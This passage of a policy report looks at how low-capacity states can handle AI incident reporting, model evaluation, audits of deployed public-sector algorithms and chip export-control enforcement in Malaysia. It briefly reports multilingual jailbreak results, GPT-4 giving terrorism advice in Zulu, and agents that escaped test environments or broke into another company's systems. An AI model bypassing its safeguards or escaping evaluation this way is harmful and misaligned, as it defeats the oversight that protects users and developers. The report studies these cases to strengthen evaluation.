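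Sector regulators already have relationships with the organisations they oversee, as Ghana's central bank does with the country's banks. Many health ministries take reports of side effects and faulty equipment, and their officials know whom to call at each hospital. Singapore has built on existing laws, adding voluntary guidance and testing tools, according to the OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*. But a health regulator may not recognise that a fault in an X-ray tool has the same cause as one in a bank's software, and general-purpose chatbots belong to no sector. The cyber incident team could take the reports that fit nowhere else and look for links among those sent to sector regulators.

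A regional desk is well suited to investigating incidents because neighbouring countries often buy the same products, and a few analysts could serve all of them. A developer may ignore one small health ministry but would find it harder to ignore ten governments asking the same question. The governments would first have to agree on who pays and whether the desk may share one member's reports with another. Officials in Southeast Asia told the OECD that they wanted help setting priorities and coordinating their own ministries. A regional desk would not solve either problem, because each country still needs an office that collects reports and can act on the desk's findings.

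Developers could also report directly to an international body, which would pass the information to every government at once. This would help low-capacity states most because it requires the least work from them, but it also has the least existing support. No international body has the power to demand reports, the United States and China would have to accept a duty on their own companies, and voluntary reports would include only what companies are willing to admit. An easier first step would be for the EU to share summaries of the incidents that developers of general-purpose models must already report to it. This would require protection for trade secrets but not a new treaty.

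Direct reporting would help more in the case of the agents that escaped from test environments than in the hospital case. A developer knows when its own test goes wrong, but it learns that an update has misplaced tuberculosis patients only if somebody in the hospital notices and finds a way to report it.

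## AI evaluation without a large national institute

If the hospital with the faulty X-ray tool had tested the update on its 100 old scans before installing it, there would have been no incident to report. AI evaluation is this kind of testing. The models behind chatbots and AI agents can do far more than sort X-rays, so testing them takes more time and more test material.

### What a test needs

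Evaluators first need access to the model, but often they can only send it requests and read the replies through a service that the developer can withdraw. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that many safety tests need more access than this because they depend on seeing the model's internal workings. Open-weight models are easier to test because their developers publish the weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can run them.

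Testing usually takes much less computing power than building a large model. Adan and colleagues examined 12 projects that evaluated AI in or for Africa between 2022 and 2025. One of them, by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, trained and tested speech recognition in two African languages with about 20 hours on high-end chips. Keeping access to chips was harder. None of the five projects that measured models' abilities had documented access to computing power after its current project, so none could count on testing future models.

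Evaluators also need test sets, which are collections of questions or tasks with an agreed way to mark the replies. Many exist only in English. To build IrokoBench, a team led by the African research community Masakhane had people translate three sets of tasks into 17 African languages, drawing on five separate short-term sources of money, models and computing credits. Finally, a team needs engineers who can draw out what a model can do and native speakers who can judge what it writes.

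A small team cannot test everything. France's evaluation institute advises evaluators to settle first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. They should then start with a light test and test in more depth only if they see a warning sign. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises this advice in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

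### The institutes and their network

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average budget of the new AI safety institutes at $10 million and their average staff at a few dozen people. It does not explain the calculation, and budgets vary widely. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while Kenya's budget for its institute does not seem to be public. Some lower-middle-income states can staff an agency of that size, as Ghana's cybersecurity authority shows. But AI developers offer very high salaries to engineers with the necessary skills, so a government would struggle to keep them.

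The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not high-income. In 2026 the members completed their first guidance on good practice for evaluators outside government.

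### What Kenya has done as a member

The network has published three joint tests. Adan and colleagues went through the reports to establish which institute did what.

| Joint test | Subject | Who ran models | Kenya's documented role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model on three benchmarks, including one in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore | None |
| February 2025 | Safety of two models in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia | Marked and analysed replies in Kiswahili |
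| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, cybersecurity | Singapore, Britain, France, South Korea, Australia, EU | Wrote ten new tasks; translated, marked and analysed Kiswahili |

Kenya has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record. Each of the last two reports has four Kenyan authors, compared with about 12 from Singapore's institute. In the third test, the Kenyan team wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and it was one of only two teams outside the lead institutes to contribute new tasks. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and marked them by its own methods.

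Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained a say in the content of the tests but no control over how they were run. They call this a control gap, which more money on the same terms would not close. But Canada, which is rich, did not run any models in these tests either, and its work on Cantonese and Farsi was much like Kenya's on Kiswahili. It is unclear from the reports whether Kenya was unable to run the tests or had agreed to a division of labour.

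Kenya could probably repeat at least the multilingual test, since the two models are open-weight and the data and scoring tools are available through Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing toolkit. It would mainly need to rent computing power. If the Kenyan team repeated the test on a newer model and published the results alone, that would be good evidence that membership had built capacity in Nairobi.

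It is also unclear who in Kenya would act on a bad evaluation result. The International Science Council (2026) reports that the country has no dedicated AI law, relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019, and gets most of its AI research funding from foreign grants and multinational companies. There seems to be no public case of a Kenyan ministry changing or cancelling an AI purchase because of an evaluation. Kenya's evaluators have begun new work, but the decisions it should inform may not have changed.

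Singapore, with about six million people, led part or all of every joint test and ran models in each. A country with a small population can therefore evaluate AI well if it has money and a capable civil service. No Malaysian institution took part in the second test, but Malay was one of its ten languages, so Malaysian officials can read the results without having paid for them. Malaysia opened a National AI Office in December 2024 and backed an ASEAN network on AI safety as ASEAN chair in 2025. The network is too new to judge by its results. It would add most by covering languages that Singapore has no particular reason to test, such as Lao or Khmer.

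### Results in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second joint test, which covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts, of which 251 were attempts at jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, though some languages got only part of the set. A third AI model judged whether each reply was acceptable, and people who knew the language then marked the same replies. The published scores are based on the human marks.

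The human part of this work takes little time. Two models answering 699 prompts produce 1,398 replies. If a native speaker needs two minutes to mark each reply, one language takes about 47 hours.

On average, one model gave acceptable replies 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percent of it. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. English did worse than several other languages on privacy.

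In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. A ministry in Nairobi choosing between them would have learned far more from the Kiswahili results than from the overall average. A gap that large is not due to chance, but many smaller gaps could be. The scores come from one run per language, and if a model fails half of 251 prompts, the margin of error is about six points either way.

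The AI judge was less dependable than the people. It disagreed with them on more than 5 percent of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. In the most common error, the judge accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. Such errors make a model look safer than it is. If 30 of 100 replies are harmful and the judge passes ten of them, the model scores 80 instead of 70.

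Testing agents was harder. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that in the third joint test the institutes translated English tasks into eight languages and used two AI judges, where they had previously used one. According to Adan and colleagues, judges and people disagreed in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most types of risk.

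Adan and colleagues note that the marking tools worked worst in the languages of those with the least control over the tools, though they do not claim that one caused the other. The earlier test is evidence against a simple link. The judge's worst language there was Japanese, although Japan co-led the exercise, and in Kiswahili it disagreed with people on no more than 5 percent of replies. Even if an automatic judge worked in a government's language last year, the government cannot assume it will work on a different kind of test.

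### Why a gap in one language matters elsewhere

In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel published a brief on building AI capacity. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training. The panel recommends developing test sets with native speakers. It also advises governments to test models in local languages, including dialects, before public services use them (Boechat 2026, *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*).

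The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, takes a similar view. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that safety training can be less effective in languages other than English, and that tests translated from English must also fit the culture, institutions and threats of the place where people will use the model.

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, mention that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. Free software can translate the request and the answer, so anyone in the world can exploit a weakness in Zulu. Evaluation in general looks like a best-shot good, which depends on the strongest contributor, but safeguards across languages look more like a weakest-link good, which depends on the weakest.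 Rich governments therefore have a selfish reason to pay for Zulu-speaking testers.

The danger is smaller while a model writes poor Zulu, because the model's instructions are less useful to an attacker. In the second joint test, the models produced more nonsense in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in other languages. As models improve in such languages, any gap in safeguards in those languages will matter more.

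### Frontier models or the systems already in use

Governments with few evaluators have to choose between testing the most advanced models and testing the AI that their own hospitals and welfare offices use. Supporters of frontier testing argue that the worst risks will not stay in rich countries. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems while under evaluation. It warns that a local failure could spread across borders and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

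Wiaterek and colleagues expect the harm from advanced AI to be worse in Africa, partly because its states are less prepared. They also argue that governments outside the international forums will miss information about risks unless someone volunteers it. Kenya is the only African state in the international network of AI safety institutes, though they write that the whole continent is excluded. Since few of the other 53 states could build an institute quickly, they recommend a permanent regional task force.

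Galdon Clavell and Magaard, by contrast, argue that the new institutes concentrate on frontier models and have no mandate to examine systems already used to score and serve people. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years.

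One audit examined a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk, so that local offices know whom to help. The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at the level that triggers an alert, the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. About three children in 1,000 are separated in this way, and the model flags the 5 percent of children with the highest scores. At these rates, scoring all 3.9 million would produce about 195,000 alerts, of which some 8,500, or one in 23, would be correct. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of its training data.

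The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The government had the audit and, presumably, staff who could read it, so a lack of capacity does not explain why it went unpublished. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that evaluation is scarce because nobody with influence requires or pays for it, and that capacity would develop if it were funded. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding AI projects.

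Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits, so it stands to benefit from this advice. They also overstate the case against the institutes. Kenya's tasks on fraud and phishing concerned everyday crime, and Singapore's institute has written about how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. But neither is an audit of a system in use. Rich states neglect this work too. According to OECD figures reported by Boechat, 83 percent of member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before deployment.

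Frontier testing is close to a best-shot good, meaning that the benefit depends mostly on the single best effort, so a second or third team running the same test adds little. A low-capacity state usually adds more by testing the AI systems in its own public services, because nobody else will do it and outsiders lack access. When Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare algorithm in the Indian state of Telangana, officials refused it access. A ministry can examine its own systems, provided its contract with the supplier allows testing.

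Local audits can also be small. An audit that Eticas published in 2021 used 2,874 records from one hospital to examine Robot Laura, a tool that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the tool's warnings were correct for 68 percent of the men it flagged and 39 percent of the women. It also tended to underestimate the danger to younger women. The audit required hospital records and competent statisticians, but no access to a frontier model.

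### What one country's results can tell another

Results travel best when they describe what a model can do, and worst when they depend on who uses it and where.

| Question | How far a foreign result helps | What to test locally |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help someone write malicious software? | A long way, for the same version | Whether a request in a local language gets a different answer |
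| Does it refuse dangerous requests? | Only in the languages tested | Refusals in local languages, marked by native speakers |
| Do its answers respect the law? | Very little | Prompts that local lawyers have checked |
| Does a medical or welfare tool work here? | Little | The tool's output on past local cases with known outcomes |

Even a carefully translated test prompt can be invalid in a country with different laws. When Canada's institute checked the Cantonese prompts, it found one meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a helpful answer was legal there.

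Medical tools sometimes need only a little local data. Researchers in Barcelona trained a model on Spanish data to read fetal ultrasound scans, then tested it on scans from 120 patients in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria. After they adapted it with scans from a few local patients, it scored above 0.98 on the same scale as the child-welfare model. They used one ordinary graphics card. But the African hospitals only supplied the scans and took no part in the analysis, so they would still need outside help to check the next version.

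Some foreign results will stay secret. Canada's institute favours openness but would withhold sensitive details, such as test data on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Withholding them is sensible, but these results matter most for the best-shot argument, and a state outside the network may get only a summary. Even governments with institutes depend on companies. Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* quotes the UN panel's finding that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share.

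Even the strongest evaluators have limits. METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess, published in October, was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A ministry that relies on foreign evaluations should therefore ask both whether a model passed and what the test could have missed.

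A small state can check its local tests of AI against what happened, which nobody can yet do for forecasts about catastrophic misbehaviour. A hospital, for example, finds out within days whether the patients its software flagged got worse.

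## Compute rules where enforcement is weak

Companies and officials in the exporting country do most of the work that compute norms require, but the norms also give some governments a job that nobody else can easily do for them. A ministry can use another country's test results, for example, but only its own customs officers can open a crate at its airport.

The compute rules in force are mostly American measures to keep advanced chips from China's military and intelligence services, so they are only partly AI safety norms. They still matter for safety because an agreement to limit dangerous training runs would need much the same licences, records and inspections.

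### Four norms and who applies them

| Norm | What companies do | What officials do in the exporting or regulating state | What officials do in the host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | The exporter applies and names the final user | A licensing officer at the US Commerce Department approves or refuses the sale | Customs officers stop chips that leave again without a permit |
| Customer checks | The data-centre operator finds out who rents its chips and who owns the customer | Investigators check the operator's files and can cut off its supply | A regulator can inspect the files, if local law allows it |
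| Training-run reports | The developer reports a run above a set size | The European Commission, for models sold in the EU, reads the report and can question the developer | Usually nothing |
| Location checks (proposed) | The chip maker builds in a way to answer a signal | Export officials follow up chips that fail to answer | Inspectors visit the address where the chip should be |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has been tightening its rules on advanced chips since October 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed one of them and began reviewing some sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie. The rule in the Federal Register limits China's purchases of a given chip to half of what American customers buy for domestic use. It also requires the Chinese buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users,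 so the bureau relies on the buyer to police access to American technology.

Reporting rules for training runs require the least from host governments. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations. If the developer rented its chips in a country outside the EU, that country's government has no part in the process and may never learn of the run.

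Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. Suppose an operator says a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a trusted server in nearby Singapore sends it a request that only that chip can answer. If the response arrives within two milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to respond. A slow response proves little, since the network may be congested, and a chip that doesn't respond may only be switched off. The check also can't show who is renting the chip. But it could give a small inspectorate a short list of addresses to visit.

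### How many countries matter

The United States and China hold about 90 percent of top AI computing power, according to the UN panel. If both applied a rule on large training runs, it would cover most of the machines capable of them. Smaller installations are more widespread. In 2025, Oxford researchers found that the largest cloud companies had AI chips for hire in just over 30 countries.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, would occupy about 39,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at a third of their top speed. The chips would draw roughly 55 megawatts. Malaysia is one of the few middle-income countries that could host such a run. It has about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, 25 times what the run would need, though a good part of that probably holds ordinary servers.

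These shares are based on where machines are located and do not show who uses them. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Johor count toward Malaysia's share.

Far more countries could matter for diversion, in which someone buys chips for a permitted country and moves them to a forbidden one. Diverting a shipment takes only a freight route, a company willing to sign for it and an official who doesn't look closely. In November 2026 the United States identified Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. All five have large economies, and Singapore is one of the best-administered states in the world.

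### Malaysia's boom and its permits

Malaysia approved data-centre investments worth 95.8 billion ringgit (about $23 billion) in the first half of 2026, or 43.9 percent of all approved investment, up from 1.25 billion ringgit, or 0.4 percent, in all of 2021. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) also reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

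Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips or require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. For part of this period, Nvidia therefore had more say than the Malaysian government over who used a Malaysian data centre.

In July 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia began to require a permit for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. Customs officers have used the rule. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), they seized 72 servers in the free trade zone of the country's main airport in June 2026 and another 30 there on 15 October. The October shipment, worth about 50 million ringgit, had arrived from one Asian country and was about to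 leave for another. Its papers described the servers as electric components. Investigators suspect that one syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts.

The two seizures are good evidence of the third step of the ladder, since officials stopped goods they would previously have had no clear reason to stop. The seizures are weaker evidence that the permit system works as a whole. If each server held eight chips, as is common, officials caught 816 chips, and nobody knows how many others got through. The government does not seem to have published how many permits it has granted or refused.

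Customs staffing is also hard to judge, because there seems to be no public figure for how many officers check chip shipments. Inspecting data centres would need few people. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, and if two inspectors spent a day at each site twice a year, the visits would take 468 working days, or a little over two full-time jobs, plus travel and paperwork. Searching air cargo is much harder, because a server can travel under any label among a very large number of legal consignments.

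The visits would be of little use without records to check against. Suppose 1,000 servers enter the country, 200 leave with permits and inspectors count 700 in data centres. Then 100 are missing, and officials know to look for them. Malaysia counts the servers that leave, but it doesn't require an import licence, so it has no reliable figure for those that enter.

### Investigations without a known result

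Malaysian police opened an inquiry into the alleged diversion of AI chips in April 2025, under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The trade ministry leads the inquiry, which also involves the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). After 19 months, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, called the inquiry very complex and announced no findings. There seems to be no public record of a Malaysian prosecution for diverting AI chips through the country. To help investigators in the October seizure, customs had called in a Malaysian firm that facilitated the shipment.

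Malaysian ministers have not given a consistent account of the investigation. Much of the suspicion concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later his ministry said that it had not cleared the company. The next day the home minister described an inquiry that Johari's ministry had been leading since 2025. These statements are compatible if the inquiry did not cover Speedmatrix, but Singapore had been looking into the Megaspeed group in 2025.

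Foreign attention increased in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over his relationship with one of Megaspeed's key officers, and American politicians called for tougher controls. Washington then put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist over suspected diversion to China. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that on 18 November Malaysia's trade minister was still waiting for Washington to officially communicate its requirements before notifying data centres. By 1 December the Malaysian government had told operators across the 117 projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven companies.

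The same day, Johari told parliament that his officials could not enforce the American rules because they did not know who was importing the chips. He asked the United States for a list of importers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that Malaysia could use the list to track shipments in a public registry.

### Singapore has a similar problem

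Singapore is richer than Malaysia and has a stronger civil service, so comparing the two helps show how much of the difficulty of enforcement comes from weak administration. In February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, some of which went on to Malaysia. A court can try a fraud case under ordinary law without deciding whether Singapore should enforce another country's export controls.

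Singapore also investigated Megaspeed in 2025. On 12 November 2026 its authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts, Teoh reports. Singapore has an able government, yet it complained of the same gap as Malaysia did three weeks later. Both had a reason to blame Washington, which had just embarrassed them, but their complaint is partly justified, because the seller and the exporting state see the original order, while the host state may see only the shipment and a customs form.

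### The American rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, American export controls covered the sale of a chip to China but generally not the rental of the same chip in a third country. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power remotely fell outside its controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre with Chinese tenants was therefore, in most cases, using a gap that Washington had left in its rules.

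Washington's own rules on chip sales were also unclear. In May 2025 the Trump administration said that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January. Quartz (2026) reports that this left open whether Chinese companies had been able to get top Nvidia chips without the necessary licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then issued guidance that companies with a Chinese parent had needed a licence all along.

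The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Two of its changes matter most to host states.

The first concerns remote access. A company needs an American licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

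12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. The duty also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received the chips. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

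At a third of their top speed, 760 H100s, the rule's threshold, would need well over a year to complete 10²⁵ operations, so the rule covers much smaller customers than a rule on frontier training would. That many chips draw about one megawatt. If half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves Chinese customers and only a tenth of that half powers AI chips, the rule would affect 70 megawatts, or about 70 times the threshold. The hardware seized in the two airport cases would draw roughly one megawatt. Chinese companies may therefore have gained far more computing power from Malaysia by renting than by smuggling, though nobody knows how much customs missed.

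The second change requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has an American headquarters or parent and the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor with less delay than a Malaysian competitor can.

### How enforcement moves to companies

Suppose a Chinese firm wants to rent 2,000 H100s in Johor. Before 19 November 2026, the Malaysian operator could sign the contract without either government's approval. Now the supplier has to find out what the chips are for, the operator has to trace the customer's owners, and an American official decides whether the sale goes ahead. The process doesn't require any Malaysian official to be involved.

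Unlike Ghana's reporting deadline, the word "knowledge" does not encourage people to avoid asking questions, because American export law treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. The new rule also requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. An operator can still deceive its supplier, but it risks losing access to chips that it cannot easily replace.

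Companies fear that loss. Banking executives told Teoh that even before the rule appeared, lenders had stopped about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia. YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's Malaysian partners, lost an eighth of its market value in a week. An investment banker said that no lender would lend to a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it. Malaysia's own permit system does not seem to have caused as much alarm in 16 months.

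The market reaction is evidence of how much Washington can threaten, but not that the rule will work. The bureau now has to process licences for five more countries, so its staff could become the bottleneck. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier remote access contestable.

Host governments still have to do some of the enforcement, because a supplier's records in California will not show that a server has left a building in Johor. The bureau says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a worse status in its export-control system. This gives governments a reason to act but does not provide inspectors, and it treats a state that cannot stop smuggling much like one that chooses not to.

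### Testing the weakest-link claim

If compute rules are a weakest-link good, smugglers will use the laxest port, and stricter checks elsewhere will achieve little. Suppose a gang wants to smuggle 1,000 servers. Ports A and B each catch half of the smuggled servers sent through them, while port C catches a tenth. The number that get through depends on whether port C can handle all 1,000.

| Change in enforcement | Servers that get through if C can take them all | Servers that get through if C can take only 200 |
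|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 580 |
| A and B catch 80 percent | 900 | 340 |
| C catches 50 percent | 500 | 500 |

The claim holds in the middle column, where smuggling falls only if port C gets help. In the right-hand column, port C has too few flights or plausible buyers to hide a large trade, so improving the two better ports does more good.

The Malaysian evidence is mixed. Customs believes that the syndicate sent its servers through Malaysia to avoid restrictions at the next destination, which fits the claim. But the syndicate apparently used the same airport again four months after losing 72 servers there. It would probably have moved if a laxer port had been easy to use, though it may have lost so few shipments overall that it saw no need.

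Remote access fits the claim less well. A company that rents out chips needs a country with capital, fast connections and plenty of electricity, since a single customer may need 50 megawatts. Few countries with weak customs services offer all three.

The source of the chips weakens the claim further. Most of the best chips come from companies that American law can reach, so the US government alone can block a sale before the goods reach any port. This makes licensing closer to a best-shot good, as long as the licensing officer can identify the real buyer. Weak ports matter mainly for chips that pass this first check because of false information. The Commerce Secretary can respond to displacement by adding countries to the rule's list of five, but each addition comes after traders have already moved.

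### Unable to enforce, or better off not enforcing

Malaysia cannot find out alone who ordered chips from Nvidia or who ultimately owns a foreign shell company, so its complaint of incapacity is fair for these tasks. But it could have required an import licence, or made data centres name their customers as a condition of approval. Officials already approve every project, 117 in all, and visit data centres as part of regular monitoring.

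Malaysia had reasons not to enforce export laws strictly. Chinese demand helped fill data centres that now account for a large share of approved investment. Strict enforcement would have mostly benefited the United States, while Malaysia would have lost customers. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim describes the country as a trading nation that welcomes investment and wants people to follow the rules. On 1 December he promised to enforce export laws and protect semiconductor trade with the United States worth 233 billion ringgit (about $57 billion). He also refused conditions that would stop China or others from investing in Malaysia or producing chips there.

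That position is a policy choice about whose rules to apply, and a larger customs service would not change it. Malaysia never agreed to help slow China's AI industry. Its government can reasonably distinguish between smuggling with false papers, which breaks Malaysian law, and a Chinese company renting computers, which until November broke no general rule in either country.

Malaysia's quick response in November 2026 suggests that it had failed to act earlier partly because the issue was a low priority. Within about two weeks of saying they were waiting for instructions, officials told operators across all 117 projects to avoid the blacklisted companies, and they apparently did so without new staff or money. But by then Washington had named seven companies as well as making a threat, so the government gained new information and a motive to act at the same time.

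If the United States gives Malaysia the list of importers, the result could show whether lack of information has held back enforcement. Lack of information was a real obstacle if Malaysia then finds missing servers and brings cases to court, but the obstacle was probably something else if the inquiry that began in April 2025 still produces no charges. The United States can also help settle the question by publishing, after the February deadline, how many Malaysian operators applied for licences and how many lost their Chinese customers instead.

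## Which kinds of assistance changed behaviour

A list of chip importers would be an unusual form of foreign assistance because it would give Malaysian officials information they can't collect themselves. Cyber capacity building has mostly supplied reviews, draft laws, courses and equipment, all of which a project can deliver without changing what officials do. In NRD Cyber Security's *Evaluating cyber capacity building*, Carolin Weisser Harris (Oxford) and Phil Sheriff (Royal Holloway) suggest, for example, judging a new cybercrime law by the investigations and prosecutions that follow it.

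The table gives the strongest evidence on behaviour from cybersecurity for eight kinds of assistance.

| Kind of assistance | Strongest evidence from cybersecurity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments and help with strategies | Kosovo improved in 8 of 19 areas between two reviews | One country, no comparison; ratings mostly describe institutions |
| Model laws | Attacks fell by 11.8 percent where states enforced the Budapest Convention | A comparison of 106 countries, but of the treaty and not of help with drafting |
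| Short training | No public study seems to compare trained officials with similar untrained ones | Most records stop at attendance |
| Equipment | Costa Rica's transport ministry, first in line for donated tools, still had no finished recovery plan in 2026 | An audit of one ministry |
| Embedded advisers | No study seems to be public | Only accounts by people who ran projects |
| Peer networks that handle live cases | Sri Lanka sent 37 requests for evidence by 2020; two INTERPOL operations led to over 1,000 arrests | Counts of real work, but no comparison |
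| Shared regional services | The Dominican Republic blocked attacks that Costa Rica had just detected | One official's account |
| Aid tied to audits or penalties | No study seems to be public | Donors have rarely attached such terms |

The lack of evidence is most surprising for training, since training is so common. *An Assessment Model for Cybercrime Investigation Capacity* (2013) reports that the Korean National Police and others were training investigators from developing countries, but that few programmes had properly checked the effect. Courses often ended with a test and a certificate, so nobody learned whether investigators used the skills in real cases. Shillair, Esteve-González and colleagues compared 80 countries to study how cybersecurity education, awareness campaigns and training affect internet use. Their method controls for other differences between countries, but it can't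 show whether a trained prosecutor handled evidence differently.

Networks that help officials with live cases keep the best records of behaviour because the help takes place during the work. Every other day, the Spanish contact point renewed a British request to save traffic records, and the messages showed that officials were acting. But cases often enter these networks because a powerful partner cares about them, and officials who work hard on a partner's case may do much less on their own cases.

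### Trials with police, mayors and auditors

Development researchers have tested help to officials more rigorously, by choosing at random who gets it. If the groups with and without help are large enough, they should be alike on average beforehand, so a later difference is probably due to the help.

Some stations in the Rajasthan police trial ignored reforms that headquarters had approved, but two of the four reforms improved police work and public satisfaction across the 162 stations involved, according to *Can Institutions Be Reformed from Within?* (Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, 2012). These were in-service training and a freeze on transfers, which kept officers in their posts. Performance also improved when the researchers sent people to report invented crimes, presumably because officers could no longer be sure whether a complainant was real.

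Brief advice can work when the task is simple. For the 2021 paper *How Research Affects Policy*, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Sending letters takes little more than a list of addresses, but no single briefing can provide the skills needed to investigate a faulty AI tool.

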